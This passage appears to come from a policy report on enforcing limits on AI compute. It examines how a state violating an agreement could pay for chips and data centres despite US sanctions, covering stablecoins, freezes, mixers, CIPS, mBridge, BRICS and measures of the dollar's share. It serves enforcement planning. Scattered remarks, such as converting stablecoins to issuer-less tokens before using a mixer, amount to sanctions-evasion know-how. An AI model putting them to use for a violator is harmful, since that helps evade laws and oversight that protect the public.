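AI hardware involves much less money than oil. The technology buyers in FinCEN's data handled $413 million, about a tenth as much as the oil companies, and they were buying many kinds of equipment, mainly for weapons. Still, that sum would buy about 13,000 H100s. Buying 10,000 would take only about 70 transfers of the average size in the data, which banks could easily miss among millions of others.

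Servers are easier to trace than oil because they have serial numbers and come from a few manufacturers, whereas traders can blend Iranian crude with other oil and sell it as Malaysian. The buyers also leave a recognisable pattern in bank records. The technology buyers in FinCEN's data got 87% of their money from likely shell companies and spent almost all of it at electronics and technology firms. American chip-smuggling cases have similarly involved money from China or Hong Kong.

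Investigators should start with the manufacturers' sales records and look for servers that are not where the buyer said they would be. They can then use bank reports to find out who paid for those servers.

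## Policing cryptocurrency and stablecoins

A government cannot use bank records to identify who paid for a server if the buyer paid in digital tokens. These tokens move on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that records how many tokens each numbered address, or wallet, holds. A user can send them to any wallet within minutes. Iran and Russia use them to get around sanctions. A government's chance of stopping such a payment depends mainly on who issued the token.

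### Who can stop a transfer

Bitcoin has no issuer, and thousands of computers keep its ledger, so no company can cancel a transfer or freeze a wallet. OFAC has blacklisted bitcoin addresses since 2018, but a listing serves only as a warning to others not to accept the coins. The warning matters most to exchanges, which swap tokens for ordinary money.

A stablecoin has an issuer, which promises to redeem each token at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Tether, a company based in El Salvador, issues the largest one, USDT. The token's software includes a list of blocked wallets, and Tether can add any holder's wallet to it, in any country, so that the holder cannot move the USDT inside.

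A7A5 is a stablecoin worth one rouble. The Russian payments company A7 launched it in Kyrgyzstan in early 2025 with the support of PSB, a Russian state-owned bank. It is formally private, unlike a central-bank digital currency, but its backers have no reason to freeze tokens at the US government's request.

### From purchase to cash

Suppose an Iranian front company in Dubai owes a Hong Kong dealer $10 million and wants to pay in USDT.

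1. The front company pays a broker in dirhams. Its bank could refuse the transfer.
2. The broker buys 10 million USDT on an exchange, which should check who the broker is. The tokens exist because some earlier customer wired dollars to Tether, which holds them in reserve.
3. The broker sends the tokens to the front company's wallet, and the front company sends them to the dealer's. Only Tether can stop these transfers.
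4. The dealer sells the tokens for Hong Kong dollars. The exchange could refuse them, and the dealer's bank could question the deposit.

When Adani paid for Iranian gas, New York banks had to handle every payment. With Tether, the dollars stay in the company's reserves while the tokens change hands, so no American institution has to approve the payment. The dealer can also spend the tokens directly instead of cashing them in.

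The United States has the most control over stablecoin issuers through their reserves. According to Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Releases PSI Report Detailing how Lutnick-Linked Crypto Firm Tether Props Up* (2026), Tether has more than $100 billion of assets in the United States, and the Wall Street firm Cantor Fitzgerald holds a large part of them. If OFAC blacklisted Tether, Cantor would have to freeze the assets it holds. This would also hurt millions of ordinary holders, so the threat is more believable when the US government demands something small, such as freezing a wallet.

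Exchanges are vulnerable too. Binance paid $4.3 billion in 2023 to settle American charges that included serving sanctioned users. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) found that flows between sanctioned users and mainstream exchanges fell by nearly 30% between 2024 and 2025, while flows through decentralised services and services that do not check customers' identities rose by more than 200%. According to Transparency International U.S. (2026), the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering, has warned about wallets that users hold without an exchange.

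### How quickly issuers freeze tokens

A freeze works only if it comes before the owner moves the tokens. In June 2023 Israel published a seizure notice for wallets linked to Tawfiq al-Law, a money changer whom OFAC later accused of helping Hezbollah receive Iranian funds. EconoTimes' *Senate Democratic Staff Cite More Than $34.6 Million in USDT Outflows* (2026) reports that 34 of the 39 wallets stayed unfrozen until March 2024, and that more than $34.6 million left them after the notice. Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, has defended the company's broader record.

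In a larger case, Iran's central bank bought more than $500 million of USDT in about a year, according to research by the analysis firm Elliptic described in Bloomberg's *Iran Turns to Crypto Assets to Offset Rial Crisis, Report Says* (2026). Elliptic relied on its own tracing and on leaked documents showing two purchases, in April and May 2025. Until June, most of the tokens went to an Iranian exchange, where Elliptic believes the central bank was buying rials to support the currency.

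On June 18, 2025, a pro-Israel group stole $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Within hours, Iran had converted its USDT into other tokens, according to Ynetnews' *Iran tries to circumvent sanctions with crytocurrency*. That week, Tether froze $37 million in wallets linked to Iran's central bank, about 7% of the USDT the bank had bought. Most of the linked wallets stayed active.

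Crystal Intelligence, a rival of Elliptic, examined wallets that the Iranian financier Babak Zanjani said he had used to sell tokens to the central bank. It traced $48.9 million through two of them in April and May 2025. Its total is much lower than Elliptic's because it covers only those two wallets.

### What the totals count

Most published figures on illicit cryptocurrency use come from companies such as TRM Labs, Chainalysis and Elliptic, which sell tracing and compliance services to banks, exchanges and governments. These companies benefit when customers think the problem is large, but they would lose business if their tracing proved unreliable. The Chainalysis figures below are taken from Crowdfund Insider's *Sanctions Evasion by States Drove Crypto Crime with Nearly 700% YoY Jump* (2026) and Gizmodo.

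| Volume in 2025 | TRM Labs | Chainalysis |
|---|---|---|
| All illicit activity | $158 billion | $154 billion |
| Received by sanctioned users | $93 billion | $104 billion |
| A7A5 | $72 billion | $93.3 billion |
| All Iranian activity | About $10 billion | $7.78 billion |
| Iranian activity classed as illicit | $580 million | Over $3 billion for networks linked to the Revolutionary Guard |

TRM Labs adds up stolen tokens and transfers into wallets that it attributes to criminals or sanctioned users on five blockchains. It leaves out wallets it cannot identify and the later laundering of the same money, so it calls the total a minimum. Chainalysis also treats its totals as conservative, and it has raised its estimate for 2024 from $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion.

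Growth rates can exaggerate changes in sanctioned users' behaviour, because a wallet's payments start to count once a government sanctions its owner or an analyst identifies it, even if the owner is doing nothing new. Garcia (2026), in *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto*, reported Chainalysis's finding that sanctioned users received 694% more in 2025 than the year before. TRM Labs attributes much of the increase in its own figures to new listings and better identification.

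The totals are also easy to misread. PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* gives $158 billion as the volume related to sanctions, but TRM Labs' report gives that figure as the total for all illicit activity, including fraud.

The two firms' estimates of illicit Iranian activity differ by a factor of about five. TRM Labs' own figures are also hard to reconcile. It estimates that Zedcex, an exchange registered in Britain, handled about $620 million linked to the Revolutionary Guard in 2024, which is more than the roughly $600 million it estimates for all illicit Iranian activity that year. It may have counted outgoing payments in one figure but not the other.

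If TRM Labs is roughly right, about 94% of Iran's token activity had no known link to crime or sanctions evasion. Much of it probably came from ordinary Iranians protecting their savings from inflation. When Iran's government shut down most of the internet during protests in late December 2025 and January 2026, the country's token volume fell by about 60% from a year earlier.

Blumenthal's staff on a Senate investigations subcommittee examined 846 wallets that governments had sanctioned or tried to seize over links to Iran and its allies. They found that 84% dealt almost entirely in USDT. That share may overstate Iran's reliance on USDT, because governments have more reason to pursue wallets that an issuer can freeze.

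### The rouble token

A7A5 is most useful to Russian importers as a first step towards dollars. They can buy it with roubles and exchange it for USDT, which foreign suppliers are more likely to accept. Chainalysis found that one service offering this exchange, with few or no identity checks, had processed more than $2.2 billion, according to a CoinDesk story carried by MEXC. An A7A5 director replied that the token mainly serves Russian trade and is legal in Russia and Kyrgyzstan.

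The $2.2 billion covers only one service, but it is a better guide to sanctions evasion than the $72 billion or $93.3 billion of total volume, because the same tokens can change hands many times in a day. TRM Labs also thinks about 34% of A7A5's trading was probably wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a token look popular.

In October 2025 the EU banned all transactions involving A7A5. The United States has also widened its sanctions on the A7 network because Iran's government was using it, according to Azattyq Asia, part of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Kyrgyzstan began acting against companies that might expose it to sanctions. Radio Azattyk, the broadcaster's Kyrgyz service, reported that 52 firms had stopped work and that the government was forcing another 57 to close.

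By July 2026 trading in A7A5 had fallen by 96%, according to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere, as assets did after earlier enforcement. When police acted against the Russian exchange Garantex in March 2025, its operators moved customers' assets to a successor called Grinex, partly by using A7A5. In *Episode 4*, an October 2026 podcast from the British defence institute RUSI, Elliptic's founder discussed how enforcement can restrict a token's liquidity and how quickly networks adapt.

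### The GENIUS Act and the August sanctions

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, in July 2025. It takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. An American issuer must back every token with a dollar of cash, short-term Treasury bills or similar assets. It must also check its customers, report suspicious activity, and be able to freeze or destroy tokens when it receives a lawful order.

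American exchanges may offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin only if the issuer can and does obey such orders. If the Treasury finds that an issuer has refused, the exchanges must stop trading its token. To keep selling to Americans in the long run, a foreign issuer must also come from a country whose rules the Treasury considers comparable to American ones, register with a US bank regulator, and keep enough reserves in the United States to cover its American customers.

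In April 2026 FinCEN and OFAC proposed rules that would require American stablecoin issuers to run sanctions programmes and to be able to block forbidden transfers, even those between third parties. However, the act's main penalty for a foreign issuer is losing American customers. An issuer that can manage without American customers has less to fear from the act than from being blacklisted by OFAC.

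In January 2026 OFAC blacklisted Zanjani, Zedcex and its sister exchange. This was the first time it had blacklisted an exchange for links to the Revolutionary Guard, according to American Banker's *What Iran's Hormuz toll and romance scams have in common*. After the August sanctions on Iran's digital-asset sector, OFAC no longer has to show such a link. Cleary notes that a foreigner could now face sanctions for paying an Iranian company through an Iranian exchange.

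Experts interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Iran crypto evasion networks test US sanctions after 100-day Treasury drive* still thought in December that disrupting the networks Iran uses to evade sanctions with cryptocurrency would take stronger enforcement and more international cooperation.

### Tornado Cash

Sanctions law works poorly against software that nobody controls. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that hides where tokens came from. If 100 people each deposit 10 tokens and later withdraw them to new wallets, an observer can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. OFAC blacklisted Tornado Cash in August 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money.

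In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that OFAC had exceeded its authority by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs. IEEPA covers only foreigners' property, and the court held that the programs were not property because nobody could own them, alter them or stop others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its blacklist in March 2025.

The ruling does not protect people who run a mixer or an exchange, or software that its owners can still change. It also does not prevent an issuer from freezing its tokens. In 2022 Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, froze about 75,000 of its tokens held in Tornado Cash. A violator hiding its payments would therefore do better to convert its stablecoins into tokens that have no issuer before using a mixer.

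### Do stablecoins extend American power?

Dollar stablecoins spread the dollar to people whose banks have no New York correspondent, and they create demand for US government debt. They also extend American control in one respect, because Tether can freeze USDT in an Iranian wallet, while the United States has no way to freeze cash in Tehran. By TRM Labs' count, stablecoins made up nearly 95% of what sanctioned users received in 2025. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) argued that the risk of a freeze can make stablecoins a poor tool for criminals.

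Critics reply that stablecoins let sanctioned users hold dollars without passing through the banks that enforce sanctions. A Senate Banking Committee advisory warned that a proposed crypto law would leave open a loophole allowing people outside the United States to pay sanctioned users in stablecoins. Evans, Davies and Farrell, in *Coercion and currency de-risking as drivers of economic disorder*, describe a paradox in American policy, in which looser crypto rules make it easier for illicit money to escape sanctions while legitimate businesses that use banks may face ever more demands.

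The critics have the stronger case for now. New York banks screen payments before they go through, but issuers usually freeze tokens only after someone has identified the wallet, and the central bank's purchases show how much money can move before that happens. Issuers could close much of this gap by screening every transfer, but that might push sanctioned users towards other tokens, which would be less convenient because bitcoin's price is volatile and few suppliers want roubles.

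### Could a violator buy chips this way?

At about $31,250 each, the price used earlier, the flows above would buy the following numbers of H100s.

| Flow | Amount | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings between A7-linked wallets and one Chinese electronics reseller | $37 million | 1,200 |
| Iranian central bank's purchases | $500 million | 16,000 |
| A7A5 exchanged for dollar stablecoins through one service | $2.2 billion | 70,000 |
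| Chainalysis's figure for the Revolutionary Guard in 2025 | $3 billion | 96,000 |

The last two rows may count the same money more than once. Still, Iran's central bank bought more than enough USDT to pay for the $312 million of H100s in the Malaysian example. A million-chip project would need about $31 billion, roughly ten times the Revolutionary Guard's total, and would be much harder to fund this way.

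Large server makers normally expect payment through a bank, so a broker would probably have to convert the tokens into ordinary money. Existing networks could handle this. TRM Labs estimates that Chinese-language escrow and underground banking networks handled over $103 billion of crypto in 2025, and $312 million would add only 0.3% to that total. Finding someone willing to supply 10,000 chips would still be harder for the violator.

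The threat of a freeze could deter a broker from selling servers to a violator for stablecoins. Suppose the broker pays $280 million for servers and sells them for $312 million in USDT. It would lose money on average if the chance of a freeze before it could sell the tokens was above about 10%. But it could sell them within hours, so the threat is weak if freezes take weeks. Planners should arrange in advance for issuers to act on freeze requests the same day.

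Even that would probably be too slow to stop a violator from renting the chips for a 56-hour training run, because the violator could pay the rent of about $1.1 million in a single transfer.

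## Judging the alternatives to dollar payments

A violator that loses access to New York banks needs another way to pay foreign suppliers. China, Russia and Europe have each built systems that could meet part of that need. Evans and colleagues trace Russia's effort to 2014. The search for alternatives sped up in 2022, when Western governments froze more than $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT.

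A planner can judge any alternative by asking four questions:

1. Can it carry payment messages without SWIFT?
2. Can it settle payments without US banks?
3. Can recipients spend the currency they receive?
4. Will its participants risk American penalties?

Engineers can solve the first two problems. The third depends on trade, and the fourth on how much each participant could lose.

| System | Messages without SWIFT | Settlement without US banks | Spendable currency | Willing participants |
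|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPS, China's yuan clearing system | Partly | Yes | Yes, mainly on Chinese goods | Some small banks, few large ones |
| SPFS, Russia's messaging system | Yes | It carries only messages | Depends on the currency | Few outside Russia |
| mBridge, a shared ledger for digital currencies | Yes | Yes | Yes, because most of it is yuan | Doubtful, because members need dollars |
| BRICS proposals | Still under study | Still under study | Poor for some members | Unknown |
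| Euro systems | No, but SWIFT is under EU law | Yes | Yes | Few in 2018 |

### CIPS

China's central bank launched CIPS in 2015. Direct participants hold an account in the system. Under rules revised in December 2025, that account must end each day at zero and cannot be overdrawn, according to GMT8 Press (2025). Indirect participants have no account and pay through a direct participant, much as Adani's Indian bank would have paid through a New York correspondent. A bank in Nairobi can pay a supplier in Shenzhen by instructing a direct participant, which pays the supplier's bank in yuan without the money passing through an American bank.

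Caixin Global's *What's Behind Yuan's Stalling Global Ascent* (2025) reports that China's CIPS payment system handled 175 trillion yuan (about $24.6 trillion) in 2024, 43% more than the year before. Growth has since slowed. According to FXC Intelligence (2026), CIPS carried an average of $99 billion a day in May 2026, only 5% more than a year earlier when measured in yuan, and roughly a twentieth of what CHIPS carries in dollars. The daily average had reached $133.5 billion in March. Some analysts linked that surge to the war with Iran, including Iran's reported demands for yuan tolls in the Strait of Hormuz, while an economist at Standard Chartered pointed to the yuan's stability and the growing number of banks on the system.

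CIPS can carry its own messages, but many of its users still send theirs over SWIFT. Fair Observer cites estimates that SWIFT messages accompanied roughly 80% of CIPS payments in 2022. That share has probably fallen, because only direct participants can use CIPS messages and their number has grown quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions* gives their number as 139 in 2024, and China's state news agency Xinhua reported 211 by the end of August 2026. Another 1,642 banks took part indirectly.

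Payments that leave SWIFT are harder for American officials to see, which can change a bank's decision even if it still needs dollars. In the first example above, the bank faced a 6% risk of punishment, just above the 5% at which it would drop the violator. If CIPS messages cut the chance of discovery from 30% to 20%, the risk falls to 4% and the bank keeps the violator as a customer.

Most recipients can use yuan, because China sells almost every kind of manufactured good. The People's Bank of China reports that the yuan's share of payments for China's goods trade reached 28.1% in the first half of 2025. Saving yuan is less attractive than spending it, because China restricts the movement of money across its borders. The main offshore markets held only about 1.6 trillion yuan ($220 billion) in yuan deposits in March 2025.

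The weakest point of CIPS is whether its banks are willing to handle payments that could expose them to sanctions. Its direct participants include China's largest banks and the Chinese subsidiaries of Western banks such as Citi and HSBC, all of which have large dollar businesses. In 2024 the bigger Chinese banks stopped accepting yuan payments from Russian companies even though CIPS was working normally. A sanctions planner should worry more about a small direct participant that has already lost its dollar accounts, as Bank of Kunlun had.

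### SPFS

Russia's central bank began building SPFS in 2014, after the first Western sanctions over Ukraine. Like SWIFT, it only carries payment instructions between banks. Two Russian banks can use it to arrange a rouble payment, which then settles through the central bank's own system. If a Russian importer wants to pay a Turkish supplier in lira, SPFS can carry the instruction, but the importer's bank still needs an account at a bank that holds lira.

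SPFS, Russia's financial messaging system, works well inside the country and kept domestic payments going after the 2022 expulsions from SWIFT. It has spread slowly abroad, with about 160 foreign participants in 20 countries by early 2024. Russia keeps their names secret, which suggests that the participants fear penalties.

The United States and the EU have made joining SPFS riskier. In June 2024, the EU banned European banks outside Russia from connecting to it. That November, OFAC warned that it considered joining SPFS a red flag and was prepared to target foreign banks that did. A bank that joins to make a few Russian payments therefore gives American investigators a reason to examine the rest of its business.

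### mBridge

With mBridge, banks pay each other in digital money issued by central banks. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Swiss-based institution owned by central banks, developed it with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2024.

Suppose a data-centre owner in Abu Dhabi owes a Chinese builder 70 million yuan, about $10 million.

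1. The owner's bank takes the equivalent in dirhams from the owner's account.
2. The bank gives up the same amount of its reserves at the UAE central bank, which issues digital dirhams to the bank's wallet on the shared ledger.
3. The bank swaps them for digital yuan with another bank that wants dirhams. The ledger completes both halves of the swap or neither, so neither bank can pay and get nothing back.
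4. The owner's bank sends the digital yuan to the builder's bank in China.
5. The builder's bank exchanges the digital yuan for ordinary reserves at the People's Bank of China and credits the builder.

The whole process can take seconds and needs neither SWIFT nor a correspondent bank. But the third step works only if some bank will buy dirhams at a reasonable price. Traders in ordinary currency markets often avoid this problem by trading through the dollar, since nearly everyone will buy or sell dollars.

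The BIS left mBridge on October 31, 2024, a week after Russia hosted a BRICS summit and promoted a payment system that would avoid the dollar. Agustín Carstens, then head of the BIS, denied that politics was the reason and said the central banks could run the project without help. He pointed out that the BIS does not work with countries under sanctions.

The central banks carried on with mBridge. In a 2022 trial, 20 commercial banks moved just $22 million over its ledger. By November 2025 it had processed 4,047 payments worth about $55 billion in total, according to Lu Lei, a deputy governor of the People's Bank of China. The average payment was nearly $14 million, so businesses and banks were using it for large payments. The digital yuan made up about 95% of the value, so mBridge looks more like a second way to pay in yuan than a platform for many currencies.

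The total value of digital yuan payments can overstate the currency's use as an alternative to the dollar. Ledger Insights' *China's digital yuan CBDC processes $2 trillion. mBridge scale revealed* reports a running total of 14.2 trillion yuan in payments by September 2025, but the average payment was only about $60. Most of those payments were probably ordinary shopping in China.

China has opened another cross-border route for the digital yuan. Li (2026) reported in *China accelerates digital yuan push as 26 banks join new cross-border platform* that banks operating in Brazil, Qatar and Thailand were among the first to sign up.

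No one has yet tested whether mBridge's members would let a sanctioned country use it. Hong Kong, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates all peg their currencies to the dollar, so their central banks need dollar reserves and good relations with Washington. The Emirati central bank opened an urgent review within two days of FinCEN's threat against Banque Misr's branches. It would probably be just as careful about a sanctioned buyer on mBridge.

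### When one country sells more than it buys

Trade in local currencies works poorly when one country sells much more than it buys, however good the payment system. In the year to March 2025, India bought about $63.8 billion of goods from Russia, mostly oil, and sold Russia about $4.9 billion. If India had paid for everything in rupees, Russia would have had $58.9 billion worth left over after paying for its Indian imports. After three such years, it would have held rupees worth about $177 billion.

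Few sellers outside India accept rupees, and India limits how freely foreigners can exchange them. Russia could invest its rupees in India, but it would then be lending to its customer instead of buying what it needs. It could also sell them at a discount, but a 5% discount on $58.9 billion would cost it $2.9 billion a year.

Something like this happened on a smaller scale. India set up a system for rupee trade in July 2022, and by May 2023 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, complained that Russia had billions of rupees in Indian banks that it could not use. Lavrov gave no total, and a billion rupees was only about $12 million, but press estimates ran to billions of dollars. Indian refiners paid for much of the oil in other currencies, including dirhams, so the unused rupees built up more slowly than in the example. In August 2025 India's central bank let foreign banks put surplus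 rupees into Indian government bonds, which earned the holders some interest but did not help them get machinery.

Adding countries helps only if their trade imbalances cancel out. Russia could pass its rupees to China if China wanted them, but India also bought about $99 billion more from China than it sold there, so Chinese exporters would already have too many rupees if India paid in them. INSTEX also depended on balanced trade.

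A violator that runs a surplus with China is in a better position because it can sell oil for yuan and then spend the yuan on Chinese servers, cooling equipment or construction. Sellers in other countries may also accept yuan if they buy from China themselves.

### What BRICS has agreed

BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and now also includes Iran and the United Arab Emirates, among others. Its members have discussed trade in local currencies since 2010, when the four original members agreed to study it.

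India hosted the 2026 summit in New Delhi on September 12 and 13 and wanted members to link their payment systems. India's central bank had asked to put links between digital currencies on the agenda, but its governor said in August that the idea was "still at the discussion stage", according to The Pioneer's *BRICS eyes CBDC, fast payment linkages, says RBI Governor* (2026). The finance ministers' statement just before the summit went little further. Mondal (2026), in *BRICS builds momentum for local currencies*, reported that a task force was still studying how payment and messaging channels might connect, and that a workshop had compared members' laws and technical systems.

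BRICS leaders left India's digital-currency plan out of their declaration, according to Business Standard's *India's Brics payment pitch falls short of leaders' declaration* (2026). They only "acknowledged" the task force's work and added that there was "no one-size-fits-all approach". Ajay Srivastava, who runs an Indian trade research group, told the newspaper that local-currency trade was unlikely to reach significant volumes without a coordinated plan. An Indian official confirmed that nobody was proposing a BRICS currency "as of now". *Unified payment, not BRICS currency, on the table* (Dey, 2026) cites sources who said there were no current plans to include central-bank digital currencies in a BRICS payment system.

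Srivastava's forecast may be too gloomy about pairs of countries that have a strong reason to avoid the dollar. Just before the summit, Russia said it already settled 90% of its trade with BRICS members in national currencies (Outlook Business' *Russia hopeful of BRICS declaration*). The figure comes from a government that wants to look immune to sanctions, and much of the trade is probably with China. Still, Russia and China moved their trade out of dollars without any common BRICS system, so a planner can infer little from the failure of the New Delhi plan about how much those two can pay each other without dollars.

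### Alternatives built by allies

Europe already has most of what it needs to pay without American banks. The European Central Bank runs T2, a system that settles large euro payments between banks. SEPA, a common standard for smaller payments, makes transfers across 36 countries work much like domestic ones, and another central-bank system, TIPS, settles instant payments (Payment Expert's *The global payment race beyond SWIFT* (2026)). Euros are also easy to spend. European banks rely on SWIFT for many messages, but SWIFT falls under EU law.

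None of this kept European companies in Iran in 2018, because being able to pay in euros did not protect their American business.

The digital euro would not change that calculation. It would be an electronic form of cash, issued by the European Central Bank, that people could use to pay shops, online sellers and each other. One of its main purposes is to reduce Europe's dependence on the American card networks Visa and Mastercard. In October 2025 the bank planned to start a pilot in 2027 and to be ready to issue the currency in 2029, if EU lawmakers passed the necessary law. Officials have discussed capping each person's holdings at around €3,000, which would be too little to pay for servers.

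Later versions for banks and companies might challenge American power more. Evans and colleagues warn that the United States and the EU could clash over digital currencies that support separate payment and clearing systems. An independent European network would weaken American sanctions that Europe opposed. If Europe supported the sanctions, it could exclude the violator from its own network too. The coalition of middle powers described earlier might find such a network especially useful, because its members could keep paying each other if Washington threatened their banks.

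### Paying for a large AI programme

An alternative to the dollar can defeat sanctions on an AI project by carrying only the payments the project cannot do without, which are small by the standards of world finance.

A programme a hundred times the size of the Malaysian data centre would have a million H100s. Under the same assumptions, its hardware and buildings would cost about $49 billion. Spread over two years of working days, the payments would come to roughly $99 million a day, or about 0.1% of what CIPS carried per day in May 2026. They would total nearly as much as everything mBridge had processed by November 2025, so they would be conspicuous there but would not obviously exceed what the ledger could handle.

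| Purchase | Cost | How a violator could pay today | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $37 billion | Yuan through CIPS, if the seller agrees | Leading makers would refuse to sell |
| Buildings and cooling | $12 billion | Local currency for labour; yuan or barter for Chinese contractors | Some imported electrical equipment |
| Electricity | $0.7 billion a year | Local currency; yuan for imported fuel | Very little |

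The existing systems could therefore handle nearly all payments for construction and energy. A violator with oil to sell could also barter for some of the construction, as Iran has done with China.

Chips are different because Nvidia and its main suppliers would turn down an order in yuan as readily as one in dollars. They have too much to lose from American penalties. Brokers might accept yuan for smuggled chips, but a million chips would take a hundred deals of 10,000 each, and manufacturers would have a good chance of noticing that so many were not where buyers said they had installed them.

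Chinese chipmakers could fill much of this gap. They already sell in yuan, and the United States has cut some of them off from its technology, so they have less to lose. Washington has tried to deter their customers instead. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. That threat might stop a cloud company in Malaysia but would do little to stop a government that had already decided to break an AI agreement. If China had enough good chips to spare and was willing to sell them, a violator could pay for the entire programme in yuan.

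## Measuring how far the world has moved away from the dollar

A violator that can pay in yuan still needs foreign banks and suppliers willing to risk their access to dollars. How many would take that risk depends partly on how much of the world's business is still done in dollars. Economists measure this by the dollar's share of central-bank reserves, currency trading, trade invoices, payments, bonds and loans. The press pays most attention to reserves, although they are the least useful measure for judging whether a bank would obey American sanctions.

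### Central-bank reserves

Central banks hold foreign currency to pay for imports and support their own currencies in a crisis. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes the mix of currencies every quarter. The dollar's share was 56.70% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 57.18% in the first, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). The longer trend comes from Prasad (2026), in *Features and Fragilities of the International Monetary System*:

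| Share of foreign-exchange reserves | 2000 | 2007 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar | 71% | 64% | 57% |
| Euro | 18% | 26% | 20% |
| Yen and pound | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| Yuan | Almost none | Almost none | 2% |
| All others | 2% | 2% | 11% |

The dollar's share of global foreign exchange reserves fell by about one percentage point a year up to 2007, while the euro was new, and by only 0.4 points a year after that. Since 2007 the euro's share has fallen almost as much as the dollar's, and the gains have gone mainly to smaller currencies such as the Canadian and Australian dollars. Canada and Australia often join American sanctions, so holding their currencies offers little protection from those sanctions.

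Changes in exchange rates distort these shares because the IMF converts all reserves to dollars before adding them up. Suppose central banks hold $60 billion in dollars and $40 billion worth of euros. If the dollar falls 10% against the euro, the euros are worth $44.4 billion and the total is $104.4 billion. The dollar's share drops from 60% to about 57%, even though the central banks haven't sold any of their reserves.

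Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025), in *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, found that exchange rates caused nearly all of the fall in the dollar's share of reserves in the second quarter of 2025. Exchange rates also explain almost all of the euro's 1.6-point gain over 2025, according to the ECB's *The international role of the euro* (2026). The fall in the dollar's share in the second quarter of 2026 was small enough to have the same cause. A 2% drop in the dollar against the other reserve currencies would produce a fall of that size, as would central banks swapping about $63 billion for other currencies.

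The IMF relies on voluntary, confidential reports for the currency makeup of reserves, and estimates it for the roughly 11% that the reports don't cover. A bigger gap is that its figures omit dollars that governments hold outside their official reserves. China's state banks now have almost as many foreign assets as its central bank, and about 70% of the commercial banks' offshore foreign-currency assets are in dollars, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026). China last disclosed the dollar share of its official reserves for 2019, when it was 55%. Japan's public pension fund has also more than doubled its foreign portfolio since 2014, to about $1 trillion.

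The dollars held by China's state banks matter more for sanctions than the central bank's reserves do. If the central bank sold dollars while the state banks bought them, the reported dollar share of reserves would fall, but the banks that Washington might threaten would have more to lose.

### Gold

The IMF leaves gold out of its currency shares. In an ECB calculation that includes it, gold made up 27% of official reserves at the end of 2025 and US government bonds 22%. At the gold price of two years earlier, gold would have made up 16% and US government bonds 26%.

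Prasad calculates that higher prices account for 96% of the rise in the value of central banks' gold since 2020. The figure is 85% for emerging and developing economies, so they did more of the buying.

Reported holdings may understate how much gold central banks have bought. The ECB puts their purchases at over 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024 and about 850 tonnes in 2025, or at least 3,850 tonnes in total. The IMF data that Prasad uses show holdings rising by only about 1,000 tonnes over those four years. Some central banks probably didn't report everything they bought, and those that fear sanctions have the most reason not to report purchases.

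### Currency trading

The Bank for International Settlements surveys currency dealers every three years. In April 2025 the dollar was on one side of 89.2% of trades, slightly more than in 2022, according to the bank's *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025). The yuan was on one side of 8.5%, and its share has grown since 2013. Each trade involves two currencies, so the shares of all currencies add up to 200%.

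The growth of yuan trading is weak evidence of independence from the dollar. Trades between the yuan and the dollar made up 8.1% of the foreign exchange market and about 95% of all yuan trading. A bank that wants to turn yuan into Malaysian ringgit will probably still convert it to dollars first.

The survey month was also unusual because President Trump announced new tariffs on April 2, the dollar fell, and investors rushed to protect themselves. Companies outside finance accounted for only 5% of trading, so the survey mostly measures how banks and funds manage their money.

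### Trade invoices and China's own trade

The invoicing currency is the one in which a contract sets the price, and the settlement currency is the one the buyer pays in. They are often the same, but a Chinese exporter can quote a price in dollars and accept payment in yuan.

In *Patterns of Invoicing Currency in Global Trade in a Fragmenting World Economy*, Boz, Brüggen and colleagues (2025) collected invoicing data from 132 countries for 1990 to 2023 and found that the share of world trade invoiced in dollars had stayed broadly stable. The dollar and euro together account for over 80%, according to *Global trade invoicing patterns* (Brüggen, Georgiadis and Mehl, 2025). In the countries with yuan data, only about 1.5% of imports were invoiced in yuan in 2023.

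The data have serious gaps. Hong Kong, Singapore and Mexico are missing, and India's figures stop in 2014. To study world trends, Boz and colleagues filled in missing years partly by assuming a country's shares had not changed, which makes a shift away from the dollar harder to detect.

The change looks much bigger in China's own figures. Its foreign-exchange regulator reports that the yuan's share of export settlement reached 50% in 2023, while the dollar's fell from 90% to 50%. If invoicing had matched settlement, $1,646 billion of Chinese exports would have been invoiced in yuan. The countries with data reported only $216 billion of imports invoiced in yuan, which would leave $1,430 billion for the rest of the world, more than the $1,373 billion it bought from China in total. Boz and colleagues estimate that the yuan's true share of China's export invoicing was about 6.5%.

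Even the settlement share is uncertain. The People's Bank of China puts it at 28.1% for goods trade, far lower than the other institution's figure, so the two evidently count different payments.

A planner needs to measure both settlement and invoicing. Settlement shows whether payments can avoid New York banks, and China has made real progress in avoiding them. Invoicing is a better guide to whether companies still want dollars, because a firm that prices its goods in dollars usually has dollar costs, debts or savings too.

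### Payment messages

In February 2026 the dollar accounted for 59% of the value of international payments sent over SWIFT, excluding those within the euro area, according to Prasad. The euro had 14% and the yuan 3%. The yuan's share had risen from about 0.3% in 2012 to a peak of 4% in 2023.

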